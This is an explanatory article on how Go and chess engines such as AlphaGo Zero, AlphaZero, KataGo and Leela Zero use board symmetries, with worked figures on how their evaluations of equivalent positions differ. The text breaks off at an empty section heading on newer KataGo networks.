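# Board symmetry in Go and chess networks: how it is used, why evaluations of equivalent positions still differ, and what forcing agreement achieves

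## Which Go and chess positions must have the same value?

Go and chess are two-player games without dice or hidden information, so every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. For most positions this value is unknown, because there are far too many possible continuations for any computer to work through. But the rules guarantee that some positions share a value. Rotating a Go board by 90 degrees leaves each stone with the same neighbours, so the player who was winning is still winning. The same holds in chess when the two colours are swapped, as long as the board is flipped with them.

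Programs that play Go and chess (engines) estimate the values of positions, and the strongest ones use neural networks trained on millions of games. The rules guarantee that equivalent positions have the same value, but a network's estimates for them can differ. For example, it may output 0.6 for a Go position and 0.1 for its mirror image, in which case at least one estimate is wrong. Engine builders can prevent such disagreements in several ways, but this may not make the estimates more accurate.

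### How an engine judges a position

Many engines follow the design of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its single network, which takes a position and computes two outputs. The policy p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, near 1 for an expected win and near −1 for an expected loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extends the design to chess with the program AlphaZero. In chess, a draw counts as 0 and v estimates the average result, so 0.5 can mean half wins and half draws, or three wins for every loss.

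The network starts with random parameters. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the parameters to bring v closer to each game's result z, and p closer to π, the move probabilities the program computed by looking ahead. Training reduces (z − v)² − π·log p plus a small penalty on large parameters, a formula with no term for rotation or reflection.

Looking ahead is the job of the search. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations through many short passes, or simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases:

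1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree and at each step takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the values found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention: U = c · P · √N / (1 + n), where P is the policy's probability for the move, n the number of visits to it, N the visits to all moves from that position, and c a constant.
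2. Expansion. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it.
3. Evaluation. The network runs once on the new position and supplies its policy and value.
4. Backup. The value travels back along the path and updates the averages and visit counts.

Suppose c = 1 and a position has 100 visits. Move A has Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 80 visits, so its bonus is 0.5 × 10 / 81, or about 0.06, and its total is 0.16. Move B has a lower average, Q = 0.05, and a lower P, 0.1. But it has only 4 visits, so its bonus is 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.2 and its total is 0.25. The next simulation goes to B. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, or in training games picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits.

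The network's value is therefore different from the engine's final evaluation after search, and the gap can be large. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The fully trained program rated 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing the most probable move, rated 3,055.

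Stockfish, the chess engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side always picks its best move, passes the resulting score up the tree, and skips branches that provably cannot affect the result. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that this method carries the largest errors up to the root, whereas AlphaZero's averaging over many positions lets the network's errors partly cancel.

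### The eight orientations of a Go board

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has an adjacent empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling the last one. In *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*, Blair puts the origin at the centre of the board, so the coordinates run from −9 to 9, and builds every symmetry from a quarter turn anticlockwise, r[a, b] = [−b, a], and a left-right reflection, s[a, b] = [−a, b]. Combining these gives exactly eight orientations, shown below for a stone at [7, 6], a common opening move near the upper right corner.

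| Orientation | Where [a, b] goes | The stone at [7, 6] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | [a, b] | [7, 6] |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | [−b, a] | [−6, 7] |
| Half turn | [−a, −b] | [−7, −6] |
| Quarter turn clockwise | [b, −a] | [6, −7] |
| Left-right reflection | [−a, b] | [−7, 6] |
| Top-bottom reflection | [a, −b] | [7, −6] |
| Reflection in the rising diagonal | [b, a] | [6, 7] |
| Reflection in the falling diagonal | [−b, −a] | [−6, −7] |

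Some positions have fewer than eight distinct versions. A lone stone at [6, 6] has only four because it lies on a diagonal, and a lone stone at the centre has one.

All symmetric versions of a Go position must have the same true value, which can be shown by working backwards from the end of the game. The rules of Go depend on which points are adjacent, which positions have already occurred, and how many points each side holds at the end, and rotating the board changes none of these. A finished game therefore has the same score in every orientation. One move before the end, the legal moves in the rotated position are the rotated versions of the original legal moves, and each leads to the same score as its counterpart, so the best available result is also the same. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues,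 2020) uses the general version of this result for decision problems of all kinds. The general version requires only that the transformation does not change the rewards or which states follow from which actions.

Write g for one of the eight orientations, gx for the position x after turning it, and g·a for the move a after turning it. A network's value is invariant if

v(gx) = v(x)

for every g and every x. The policy should not stay the same, because the good moves turn with the board. It should satisfy

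p(g·a | gx) = p(a | x),

so that the probability of the stone at [7, 6] in the original equals the probability of the stone at [−7, 6] in the left-right mirror image. The technical word is equivariance, which *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains as an output that changes in a predictable way when the input rotates; Go boards are among its examples. Equivariance can constrain even a single position. The empty board looks the same in all eight orientations, so an equivariant policy must give the four points [±6, ±6] equal probability for the first stone.

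The position x has to contain more than the stones now on the board. Go's ko rule forbids a move that would bring back an earlier position, so two boards with identical stones can have different legal moves. AlphaGo Zero's input therefore consists of 17 grids. Eight show the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one marks whose turn it is. A correct rotation must turn all the stone grids together, because rotating only the current board would make it inconsistent with the earlier positions.

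Exchanging Black and White almost preserves the value in Go as well. The value can change because of komi, the points White receives for moving second. Komi is not visible on the board, so Silver and colleagues included the grid that shows which colour is to move.

### What remains in chess

Chess has fewer symmetries than Go because some of its rules depend on direction. Pawns move only towards the opponent's side, and castling, a joint move of king and rook, differs between the left and right sides of the board. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used the remaining symmetries to test chess engines.

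Every chess position has an equivalent with the colours swapped. White's pieces become Black's and vice versa, the board flips top to bottom so that pawns still advance towards the far side, and the castling rights and the turn to move pass to the other player. A white pawn on e4 becomes a black pawn on e5. Chess programs often number the squares from 0 (a1) to 63 (h8), and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Flipping, Mirroring and Rotating* gives the flip as a single binary operation, an exclusive-or with 56, which sends square 28 (e4) to square 36 (e5). Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine on the AlphaZero pattern, scores a position for the player to move, so it should give both positions the same value. An engine that scores for White should output the same number with the opposite sign.

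Reflecting a chess position left to right preserves its value only if neither side can still castle. Castling requires the king to be on the e-file, and reflection moves it to the d-file, where the rules don't allow castling. Reflection doesn't affect how pawns move, since they advance straight ahead and can capture to either side.

All eight orientations are equivalent only when the board has no pawns and neither side has castling rights. A quarter turn would make the pawns move sideways, and a half turn without swapping the colours would make them move backwards. Endgame tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, use the same distinction to save space. Without pawns, a tablebase generator needs to consider one of the kings on only 10 of the 64 squares, since rotations and reflections cover the rest. With pawns, only the left-right reflection remains,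 which cuts the squares for one pawn from 48 to 24.

The value of a chess position also depends on the moves that led to it. A third repetition is a draw, and so are fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's chess input therefore includes repetition markers and a count of moves without progress, alongside eight board positions and each side's castling rights. Flipping the boards and swapping the castling rights between the two sides gives an equivalent position only if the repetition markers and move count stay the same.

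Reflecting the policy is more complicated in chess than in Go, where a move is just a point. AlphaZero describes a chess move by its starting square and one of 73 kinds of movement, such as "three squares north-east", so its policy has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 numbers. *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (2020) shows that reflecting only the 8 × 8 grid gives the wrong move, because this changes the starting square but not the direction. When the board is reflected left to right, north-east must also become north-west.

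### What a disagreement proves

A difference between outputs on equivalent positions, a violation for short, proves an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Let t be the unknown true value, and let u and w be a network's values for two equivalent positions, a distance d apart. Going from u to w by way of t cannot be shorter than going directly, so

d = |u − w| ≤ |u − t| + |w − t|.

If the outputs for two equivalent positions differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so at least one output is wrong by d/2 or more. With outputs of 0.6 and 0.1, d is 0.5 and one of them is off by at least 0.25. Both are off by exactly 0.25 if the true value t is 0.35. Under perfect play, however, the only possible results are −1, 0 and 1, so the larger error is at least 0.6. When all eight orientations are evaluated, the same reasoning applies to the highest and lowest outputs. Fluri and colleagues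 point out that this does not show which output is wrong.

The proof requires a measure of value that is the same for both positions, such as the result of perfect play. The network learns to predict the average result of the engine's own games, which may differ between equivalent positions. For example, a program that plays worse in the upper left corner than in the upper right will score worse in one orientation. Its network could predict those results exactly and still violate the symmetry, which would be an error about the game of Go but not about the games in the training data.

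The argument is weaker still for the policy, because several moves can be equally good. A network that always plays its first stone in the upper right corner violates the equivariance equation but plays no worse as a result. Van der Pol and colleagues obtain an equivariant best policy by dividing the probability evenly among equivalent moves, and they acknowledge that this is one of several possible choices.

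Agreement, however, proves very little about accuracy. Suppose the true value is 1 and the network outputs 0.2 in both orientations. Then d = 0, but both outputs are wrong by 0.8. Another network that outputs 0.7 and 1.0 for the same pair clearly violates the symmetry, yet its largest error is only 0.3. A network that outputs 0 for every position passes every invariance test. Large violations are rare in strong chess engines, but a symmetry test cannot detect error that is the same in every orientation. Fluri and colleagues warn against fully trusting a model merely because it passes simple consistency checks.

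### Four ways to use a symmetry

Engine builders can bring these facts into a program at different points:

- Symmetry augmentation trains the network on rotated or reflected copies of each position, as AlphaGo Zero's training did.
- Orientation averaging runs the network on several orientations of a position, turns the resulting policies back and averages the outputs; the player in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses all eight.
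- Canonical orientation turns all equivalent positions to one fixed representative before the network processes them, the idea behind a training format in the Leela Chess Zero release notes that the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* quotes.
- Weight tying forces groups of the network's parameters to be equal, so that its output is invariant by construction; in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) this cut the number of parameters about eightfold.

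Augmentation does not guarantee that the trained network will give equivalent positions the same value. Averaging guarantees this only if it covers every orientation, rather than a sample of a few.

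## How did AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero use symmetry, and why did AlphaZero stop?

Between 2014 and 2018, overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, built four Go programs. The first used the eight orientations of the board only in training. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero used them in both training and play, and AlphaZero used them in neither.

### Rotated boards in training only

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to predict the next move in human games from the online KGS Go Server. Their data held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games. Each time it built a training batch, the program picked one of the eight orientations at random for each position. Over many passes through the data, this trained the network on the same position in different orientations without storing eight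 copies of it.

The finished network predicted the human move in 55% of test positions. A 10-layer version scored 55% on the training data and 54.5% on new positions, so it had memorised very little. But the paper reports no run without the rotated boards, so these figures don't show how much the rotation helped.

During play, the program gave the network the current position without rotating it and played the move with the highest probability. This was enough to beat GnuGo, an older search-based program, in 97% of games. If the network ranked a worse move first in the mirror image of some position, nothing in the program would correct it.

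### AlphaGo: eight orientations at once, or one at random

AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. To train the policy network, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*) took 28.4 million KGS positions and computed all eight orientations of each in advance, which gave about 227 million examples. Training used 340 million batches of 16, enough to use every example about 24 times.

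AlphaGo's developers decided against building symmetry into the network's filters, the small pattern detectors that it applies all over the board. Citing Maddison and colleagues, they argued that symmetric filters hurt larger networks by keeping them from detecting asymmetric patterns. The evidence for this was thin, because symmetric filters lowered a six-layer network's accuracy only from 49.6% to 49.4% in that earlier test, and Maddison and colleagues described this as a benefit that disappears in larger networks, not as harm.

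AlphaGo instead applied the symmetry while the program was running, and the paper describes two ways to do it. The first is orientation averaging over all eight. If d₁, …, d₈ are the eight transformations and s is the position, the averaged value is

v̄(s) = ⅛ · [v(d₁(s)) + … + v(d₈(s))].

The second way picks a single orientation at random for each evaluation and leaves the averaging to the search.

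Silver and colleagues tested the first way on a policy network with 256 filters per layer. It played against AlphaGo's usual policy network, which had 192 filters and ran in one orientation. In one set of games the networks chose moves directly, and in the other each guided AlphaGo's search.

| Orientations averaged | Human moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per evaluation |
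| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 2 | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 ms |
| 4 | 56.9% | 69% | 14% | 27.6 ms |
| 8 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

Averaging over orientations made the predictions slightly better, and more than half of the gain came from adding the second orientation. The paper's main accuracy result, 57.0%, is the average over all eight orientations.

The accuracy column also shows that the network was not equivariant, even though its training data contained every orientation of every position. An equivariant network would give the same policy for all eight orientations once the outputs were mapped back, so averaging them would change nothing. Averaging raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, so it changed the most probable move in at least 1.1% of the test positions. The share is probably higher, because a change from one wrong move to another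 doesn't affect accuracy, and changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right.

With search, averaging over eight orientations made AlphaGo play much worse. The network that won 55% of its games with one orientation won 5% with eight, probably because averaging took eight times as long. AlphaGo sent a position to the policy network only after the search had visited it enough times, and it adjusted that threshold to what the hardware could handle. Until the network's output arrived, the search used a much cruder policy, so a slower network could guide the search at far fewer positions.

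So for actual play AlphaGo used the second way, with one random orientation for each run of either network.

### How AlphaGo Zero evaluates one position

AlphaGo Zero kept both uses of symmetry. Silver and colleagues added rotated copies of positions to its training data. In each copy, the target move probabilities π must rotate with the board, while the game's result z stays the same.

During search, the program does the following each time it reaches a new position:

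1. It puts the position in a queue. The network processes the queue in batches of eight, which are eight different positions and not eight orientations of one.
2. It picks one of the eight orientations at random, each with probability 1/8.
3. It turns all the input grids to that orientation.
4. It runs the network once on the turned board. The output is a value and 362 move probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing.
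5. It turns the 361 point probabilities back with the inverse transformation. The value and the probability of passing need no change.
6. It stores the probabilities with the position's moves and sends the value back up the path as usual.

Suppose the randomly chosen symmetry is a quarter turn anticlockwise, and the best move is at [7, 6]. On the turned board, that point is at [−6, 7]. If the network gives [−6, 7] a probability of 0.3, a quarter turn clockwise maps that probability back to [7, 6], and the search stores P = 0.3 for that move.

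Minigo, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, shows how these steps look in code. Its file *symmetries.py* (Google, 2018) lists the eight transformations with their inverses. The unchanged board, the half turn and the four reflections are each their own inverse, while the two quarter turns undo each other. A comment in the file shows a quarter turn changing a tiny board from 1 2 over 3 4 to 2 4 over 1 3. Applying the same quarter turn again instead of its inverse would give 4 3 over 2 1, and a move meant for one corner would end up in the opposite one.

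Minigo picks an orientation separately for each position in a batch. To return the policy to the original orientation, it removes the last entry, which is the pass, arranges the rest as a square, transforms the square and flattens it again. For training examples, it picks a random number from 0 to 7 and uses the three binary digits to decide whether to flip the board along one axis, whether to flip it along the other, and whether to swap rows and columns. The eight combinations produce exactly the eight orientations, and the code applies the same one to the board and to the target probabilities.

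### What the random choice averages out

The random orientation costs no extra network runs, yet over a whole search it does much of the work of an average. Write m(x) for the mean of the network's eight values for a position x. In orientation g the network outputs

v(gx) = m(x) + e(g, x),

where e is the deviation that belongs to that orientation. By definition, the eight deviations add up to zero. The Q of a move is the average over the many positions that the search has evaluated beyond it, each in its own random orientation, so positive and negative deviations tend to cancel. If a typical deviation is 0.08, the average deviation over n positions is roughly 0.08/√n, which is 0.01 after 64 positions.

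Averaging all eight orientations would remove the deviation at every position. But a search of 1,600 simulations would then need up to 12,800 network runs instead of 1,600, or it could evaluate only 200 positions with the same 1,600 runs. Neither method corrects an error in m(x) itself, such as a capture that the network misjudges in every orientation.

The 1/√n rule is only approximate, because the search returns to moves that look good instead of sampling positions neutrally. A move can look good because the first position beyond it happened to be evaluated in an orientation that overrated it. Later evaluations would correct this, but the search may not make them.

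The search averages values but not move probabilities, which it stores once for each position, from one orientation. If a good move has not yet been visited, its Q is 0, and with an exploration constant c of 1 its total score is P·√N, where P is its stored probability and N is the number of visits to all moves from that position. If the other moves keep a score of 0.2, a move with P = 0.1 gets its first visit after about 4 visits to the others, and a move with P = 0.01 after about 400. An orientation that gives a good move too low a probability can therefore delay its first visit or prevent it for the whole search. The effect can also last beyond one search, because after each move AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree that it still needs, including the stored probabilities. In training games, the program mixed random noise into the policy at the current position, with a weight of 25%,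 so that the search could try any move there.

A single evaluation is still not invariant. For a position and its mirror image, the program picks from the same eight possible values with the same probabilities, so the expected value is m(x) for both, but the value it gets depends on the pick. If a network outputs 0.6 in four of the orientations and 0.1 in the other four, the mean is 0.35, which the network never outputs. Two separate evaluations then have an even chance of differing by 0.5, even if both are of the same board.

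### Why AlphaZero dropped both uses

AlphaZero neither trained on rotated copies of positions nor rotated the board during search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explained in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero assumes no symmetry so that it could handle a broader class of games. Pawns and castling rule out most rotations and reflections in chess, and shogi (Japanese chess) is asymmetric too, so rotated copies would often teach the network false values.

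Keeping the rotations for Go alone would have defeated DeepMind's purpose, which was to show that one algorithm could learn Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero used the same settings for every game apart from the exploration noise and the schedule for the size of training steps. Nothing in the paper suggests that the rotations had done any harm in Go.

To see how dropping symmetry affected playing strength, DeepMind matched AlphaZero against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported a 100-game match at one minute per move, which AlphaZero won 60 to 40. That is weak evidence of an advantage, since two equally strong programs would produce a result at least this lopsided about 6% of the time. In the match they reported in 2018, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero won 61% of the games, a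 lead of about 78 Elo points. They concluded that a general method can recover the performance of one that used symmetry to generate eight times as much data.

Although the eight copies of a position provide eight times as much data, they come from the same game and carry the same result and search probabilities, so the extra copies add no new information about who wins. They give the network practice in the other orientations. AlphaZero trained without them, so it had to come across those patterns in its own games.

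AlphaZero also used more computation in training. Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used batches of 4,096 positions and AlphaGo Zero used batches of 2,048, for totals of about 2.9 billion and 1.4 billion positions. AlphaZero's training for Go took 13 days, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. It also updated one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero generated games with its best network so far and replaced that network only when a new one won more than 55% of a test match. Because of these other differences, AlphaZero's 61% win rate against AlphaGo Zero can't be read as the effect of removing symmetry. The match also didn't include the strongest AlphaGo Zero, a larger version that trained for 3.1 million steps over 40 days.

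Even so, the result supports the conclusion that a Go program can reach the strength of the three-day AlphaGo Zero without using rotations anywhere. The match can't show whether AlphaZero's network gave equal values to rotated boards, because a program can win most of its games while misjudging some positions more in one corner than in another, especially if its search catches the mistakes. The main text of both AlphaZero papers gives only ratings and match scores as evidence on Go, and doesn't compare the network's outputs across orientations.

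AlphaZero's evaluations of equivalent positions probably differ more than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo's policy network still preferred different moves in different orientations after training on all eight, and AlphaZero's network had no such training. AlphaZero's search also stopped choosing a random orientation for each evaluation, which had helped errors average out. The positions searched after a given move mostly share the same stones, and AlphaZero evaluated them all in the same orientation. If the network overrates a group of stones because it is in the upper left corner, it may do so in thousands of these positions, and averaging their evaluations won't remove the error.

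## How does KataGo use symmetry, and how much do Go networks still vary with orientation?

AlphaZero did not use rotations, but the two best-known open-source Go programs that followed AlphaGo Zero kept them. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017 as a public copy of AlphaGo Zero. David Wu released KataGo in 2019 with the same basic design and many changes that reduced the computation needed for training. Anyone can run these programs, so users have been able to compare each program's outputs for equivalent positions, which was not possible from DeepMind's match results.

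Both programs display a value v as a win rate between 0% and 100%. A value of 0 becomes 50%, and a difference of 0.02 in v becomes one percentage point. They name each point by a column letter, counted from left to right (skipping I), and a row number, counted from bottom to top, so D4 is fourth from the left and fourth from the bottom.

### Random orientations in training and play

In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* (2020), a forum thread about Leela Zero, Wu recommended training a Go network as Maddison and colleagues had, by giving each position a random orientation as it enters training. This was general advice, not a description of KataGo's code. He added that a network trained this way will not become fully symmetric in practice. It starts with random parameters that have no symmetry, and it learns the orientations of each position in a different order.

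KataGo also turns the board at random each time it runs the network during play. This setting, nnRandomize, is on by default in *gtp_example.cfg*, the sample settings file that comes with the program. Users can also fix the random seed in that file to repeat a search with the same orientations.

KataGo keeps network outputs in memory in case a different order of moves leads to the same position. By default it can store 2²⁰ (about a million) of them. When the search reaches a stored position again, it reuses the output from whichever orientation was used the first time, so repeat visits don't average out the deviation.

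Another user in the thread, jann, argued that random orientations in self-play also help training. If the network recognises a strong move in only one orientation, some self-play searches will use that orientation by chance and find the move. The move probabilities from those searches then become training targets, which augmentation presents in all eight orientations. The mechanism is plausible, but jann offered no measurements, and AlphaZero became very strong without it.

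### Averaging at the current position

The search stores move probabilities from a single, randomly chosen orientation. If that orientation happens to give poor probabilities, the effect is greatest at the root, the position in which the program has to choose a move. KataGo therefore has an option to run the network on several orientations of the root and average the results.

In version 1.8.0, KataGo changed how this option picks orientations. Earlier versions could draw up to 16 and might draw the same one repeatedly. The newer method never repeats one and stops at eight. Let σ be the standard deviation of the network's eight outputs for some move or value. With repeats allowed, the average of n draws typically misses the true eight-way mean by

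σ/√n.

Without repeats, the typical miss is

σ/√n · √((8 − n)/7).

Drawing orientations without repeats reduces the typical miss from 0.50σ to 0.38σ for four draws, and from 0.35σ to zero for eight, because eight draws then cover every orientation. When repeats were allowed, even 16 draws left a typical miss of 0.25σ and on average omitted about one of the eight orientations.

The full average adds only seven network runs per search, or about 1.4% at the sample settings file's limit of 500 visits per move. AlphaGo's test, by contrast, averaged at every position the policy network evaluated. KataGo still evaluates each position below the root in one random orientation, so its final evaluation can differ between equivalent positions.

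Random orientation and root averaging both change the numbers that the search receives from the network, but not the network's parameters.

### Searching one copy of each equivalent move

KataGo's third use of symmetry, root symmetry pruning, only reduces the amount of search. If a rotation or reflection leaves the board unchanged, some of the legal moves are equivalent, and KataGo searches only one from each equivalent group. This pruning is also on by default. The code accounts for ko, but according to a comment in the settings file, the pruning is not theoretically perfect under superko, the rule against repeating any earlier position.

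On an empty 19×19 board, pruning reduces the 361 possible first moves to 55. If Black starts at D4, which lies on a diagonal, one reflection still leaves the board unchanged, and pruning reduces White's 360 replies to 189. If Black starts at D3, no symmetry remains, so there is nothing to prune. Most positions in a real game also have no symmetry, so pruning matters mainly in the first few moves.

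After the search, KataGo copies the results for the searched move to its symmetric equivalents. It therefore displays identical win rates and probabilities for those moves, even if the network's outputs for them differed.

### Mirror-image moves in KataGo's test logs

KataGo's source code includes logs of short test searches, which developers can compare between versions to detect unintended changes. One of them, *symmetry.txt.log*, comes from version 1.12.3 and records searches on several empty or nearly empty boards. Random orientation and pruning were off, so the network received each board as the test specified it, and the log shows which equivalent moves the network itself favors.

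The test enters the same empty board twice, once as 13 columns by 7 rows and once as 7 columns by 13 rows. KataGo computes the same identifying number for both boards, because that number doesn't depend on a position's orientation. Each search had ten visits, and its two leading moves were mirror images of each other.

| Board as entered | Win rate for Black after search | Policy for one leading move | Policy for its mirror image |
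| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13×7 | 46.0% | D4: 41.8% | K4: 45.3% |
| 7×13 | 47.1% | D10: 47.5% | D4: 39.0% |

All four probabilities, which average 43.4%, should be equal, but the highest exceeds the lowest by 8.4 percentage points. The violation is visible even without turning the board, because the empty 13×7 board is its own mirror image.

The gap between the win rates is much smaller, at 1.1 points, and ten visits are very few. With 20 visits instead of ten, the win rate on the 7×13 board rose from 47.1% to 48.2%, so doubling the search changed the result about as much as turning the board did. The unequal probabilities had little effect on the search's main line, which was D4, K4, L4, L5 on the 13×7 board. On the 7×13 board it began D10, D4, D3, E3, which is the same sequence after a quarter turn.

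On the empty 19×19 board, the search examined four of the eight equivalent corner moves next to the diagonals: Q3, R4, Q17 and C4. The network gave them probabilities between 8.6% and 9.0%. It was less consistent after Black played D4. Reflecting the board in the diagonal through D4 pairs up White's equivalent replies. The logs include both probabilities for three of these pairs, and the move on the same side of the diagonal had the higher probability each time.

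| White's reply below the diagonal | Policy | Mirror image above the diagonal | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R16 | 13.6% | Q17 | 11.0% |
| R4 | 13.6% | D17 | 10.9% |
| Q3 | 12.6% | C16 | 9.6% |

If the differences were random, the larger number would fall on the same side in all three pairs a quarter of the time, so three pairs are weak evidence of a systematic difference between the sides. But the gaps are also similar in size, between 2.6 and 3.0 points.

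KataGo's *symmetry_with_pruning.txt.log* repeats the test with pruning on, which shows how much search pruning saves. A ten-visit search uses one visit on the root and nine on moves. Without pruning, all nine went to Q3, R4, Q17 and C4 on the empty 19×19 board, which are four symmetric versions of one move. With pruning, seven went to R16, another version of the same move, and two to Q16, a different move.

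Pruning also hid the violations in the output. On the 13×7 board, KataGo kept K4 and displayed its 45.3% for D4 too, in place of the network's 41.8%. After Black's D4 on the large board, it kept Q17, D17 and C16 and copied their results to the other three replies. It kept the move with the lower probability in those three pairs, but the move with the higher one on the 13×7 board. KataGo was picking one move to represent each pair without assessing which estimate was better. When Black started at D3 instead, no replies were equivalent, and the two logs contain the same numbers.

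These figures come from a small network with six blocks of layers, from early in its training run. Its file name records about 27 million positions of training data, while the final 40-block network from the same run, listed on KataGo's *Releases* page, had about 1.2 billion. The developers also chose the boards for testing their code, and a few empty boards cannot show how often the network's outputs vary with orientation in ordinary games.

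### One Leela Zero position in all eight orientations

Leela Zero's code, by Pascutto (2017) and other contributors, can run the network on one specified orientation, average its outputs over all eight, or pick one orientation at random. Leela Zero uses the random mode in play.

KataGo also has a shortcut for the early opening. Before running the network, it checks whether it has stored an output for any of the other seven orientations. If it has, it reorients the stored policy to match the current board and reuses the result. Equivalent opening positions can therefore get identical outputs, but both outputs include the deviation from whichever orientation came up first. After a restart, KataGo may randomly pick a different orientation and give both positions a different value than before. It doesn't use this shortcut when generating training games.

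In the forum thread, Dave Sigaty analysed one position with Leela Zero six times, restarting the program after each run of about 340 to 400 simulations. The runs produced significantly different win rates and spread their visits differently over the moves. Another user, xela, explained that the program draws new random orientations on each run and that, when several processor threads search at once, the order in which they finish also changes the result.

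xela ran the network on that position in each of the eight orientations, without search, to isolate the effect of orientation. The position was an unclear fight in which White could save some stones by giving something up elsewhere. The table shows White's win rate and the policy's probabilities for the three most important moves.

| Orientation | Win rate | H18 | O19 | J17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
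| 1 | 70.1% | 56.0% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 32.7% | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 46.7% | 31.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 51.5% | 20.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 41.8% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 68.3% | 64.6% | 21.3% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 23.1% | 9.8% |

The win rates differ by up to 17.9 points, so at least one is wrong by about 9 points or more. The mean win rate is 72.9%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. The policy's highest-probability move is H18 in seven orientations and O19 in the other. The probability of J17 varies the most in relative terms, from 1.7% to 23.4%.

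If the deviations at different positions were independent, averaging over 400 of them would reduce a 6-point deviation to about 0.3 points. Sigaty's runs were nearly that long but still differed noticeably. Competing threads may explain part of the difference, but the policy probably contributes too. A search that starts with the policy at 53% for O19 explores different continuations from one that starts with it at 65% for H18, so the two searches average over different positions. By comparing the visit patterns with his table, xela guessed that one of Sigaty's runs had drawn orientation 2 at the root and two others orientation 7.

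Averaging all eight orientations at the root would give H18 a probability of 49.6%, O19 26.7% and J17 11.1% on every run. This would remove one cause of the variation, but the search would still use random orientations deeper in the tree. xela expected the win rates to end up in the same place after about a thousand simulations, but acknowledged that he was relying on intuition and experience because he knew of no rigorous proof for a search guided by an asymmetric network.

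Wu suggested in the same thread that the differences could serve as a crude indicator of the network's certainty, because in his experience the eight outputs usually agree more closely on positions the network handles well. The large spread in this unclear fight fits that pattern, but a single position cannot confirm it. A narrow spread also doesn't guarantee an accurate evaluation, since the network can make the same mistake in all eight orientations.

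### A complaint about unequal mirror moves

A user of Online-Go.com, where people play Go and get computer reviews of their games, reported a much smaller difference in *Minor AI Bug*. Both players had opened on the 4-4 points in the corners, which made the board symmetric from top to bottom. The review gave a win-rate change of −0.1 for Black's move at F17 and −0.3 for its mirror image, F3. For C14 and C6, another mirror pair, it gave −0.4 and −0.3. The user wondered whether the network was biased toward some directions and whether the error might be larger in complicated positions.

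Nothing in Leela Zero's network forces it to give equivalent positions the same output, but the program around it does use symmetry, turning the board at random for every evaluation, as AlphaGo Zero did. Two of the replies were therefore only partly right. One said that programs of the AlphaGo Zero type explicitly do not deal with symmetry, and the other said that Leela Zero was meant to learn without human ideas, including symmetry. A third reply came closer by pointing out that a reversed input is a different input to the network.

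Part of the difference may come from the move history, which would not violate the invariance equation. Leela Zero's network receives the last eight board positions, and here only the current one is symmetric. The players placed their four stones one at a time, so one move earlier a corner was still empty and the board had no top-bottom symmetry. Reflecting the whole input would therefore produce a different history. An equivariant network must give F17 in one history the same probability as F3 in the reflected history, but it may give F17 and F3 different probabilities within the same history. Ko plays no role here, so the two moves have equal true values, and any difference in the network's values is an error that averaging over all eight orientations might not remove.

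This complication doesn't arise on KataGo's test boards. An empty board has no earlier moves, and a lone stone at D4 stays in place when the board is reflected across the diagonal through that point, so in both cases the move history has the same symmetry as the board.

The user proposed rotating more complicated positions and measuring how much the win rates change, and thought differences below one percentage point would hardly matter. The 17.9-point spread in xela's position is far larger, but the two cases are not directly comparable because xela measured the network alone, while the review's numbers came after a search.

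### Newer KataGo networks

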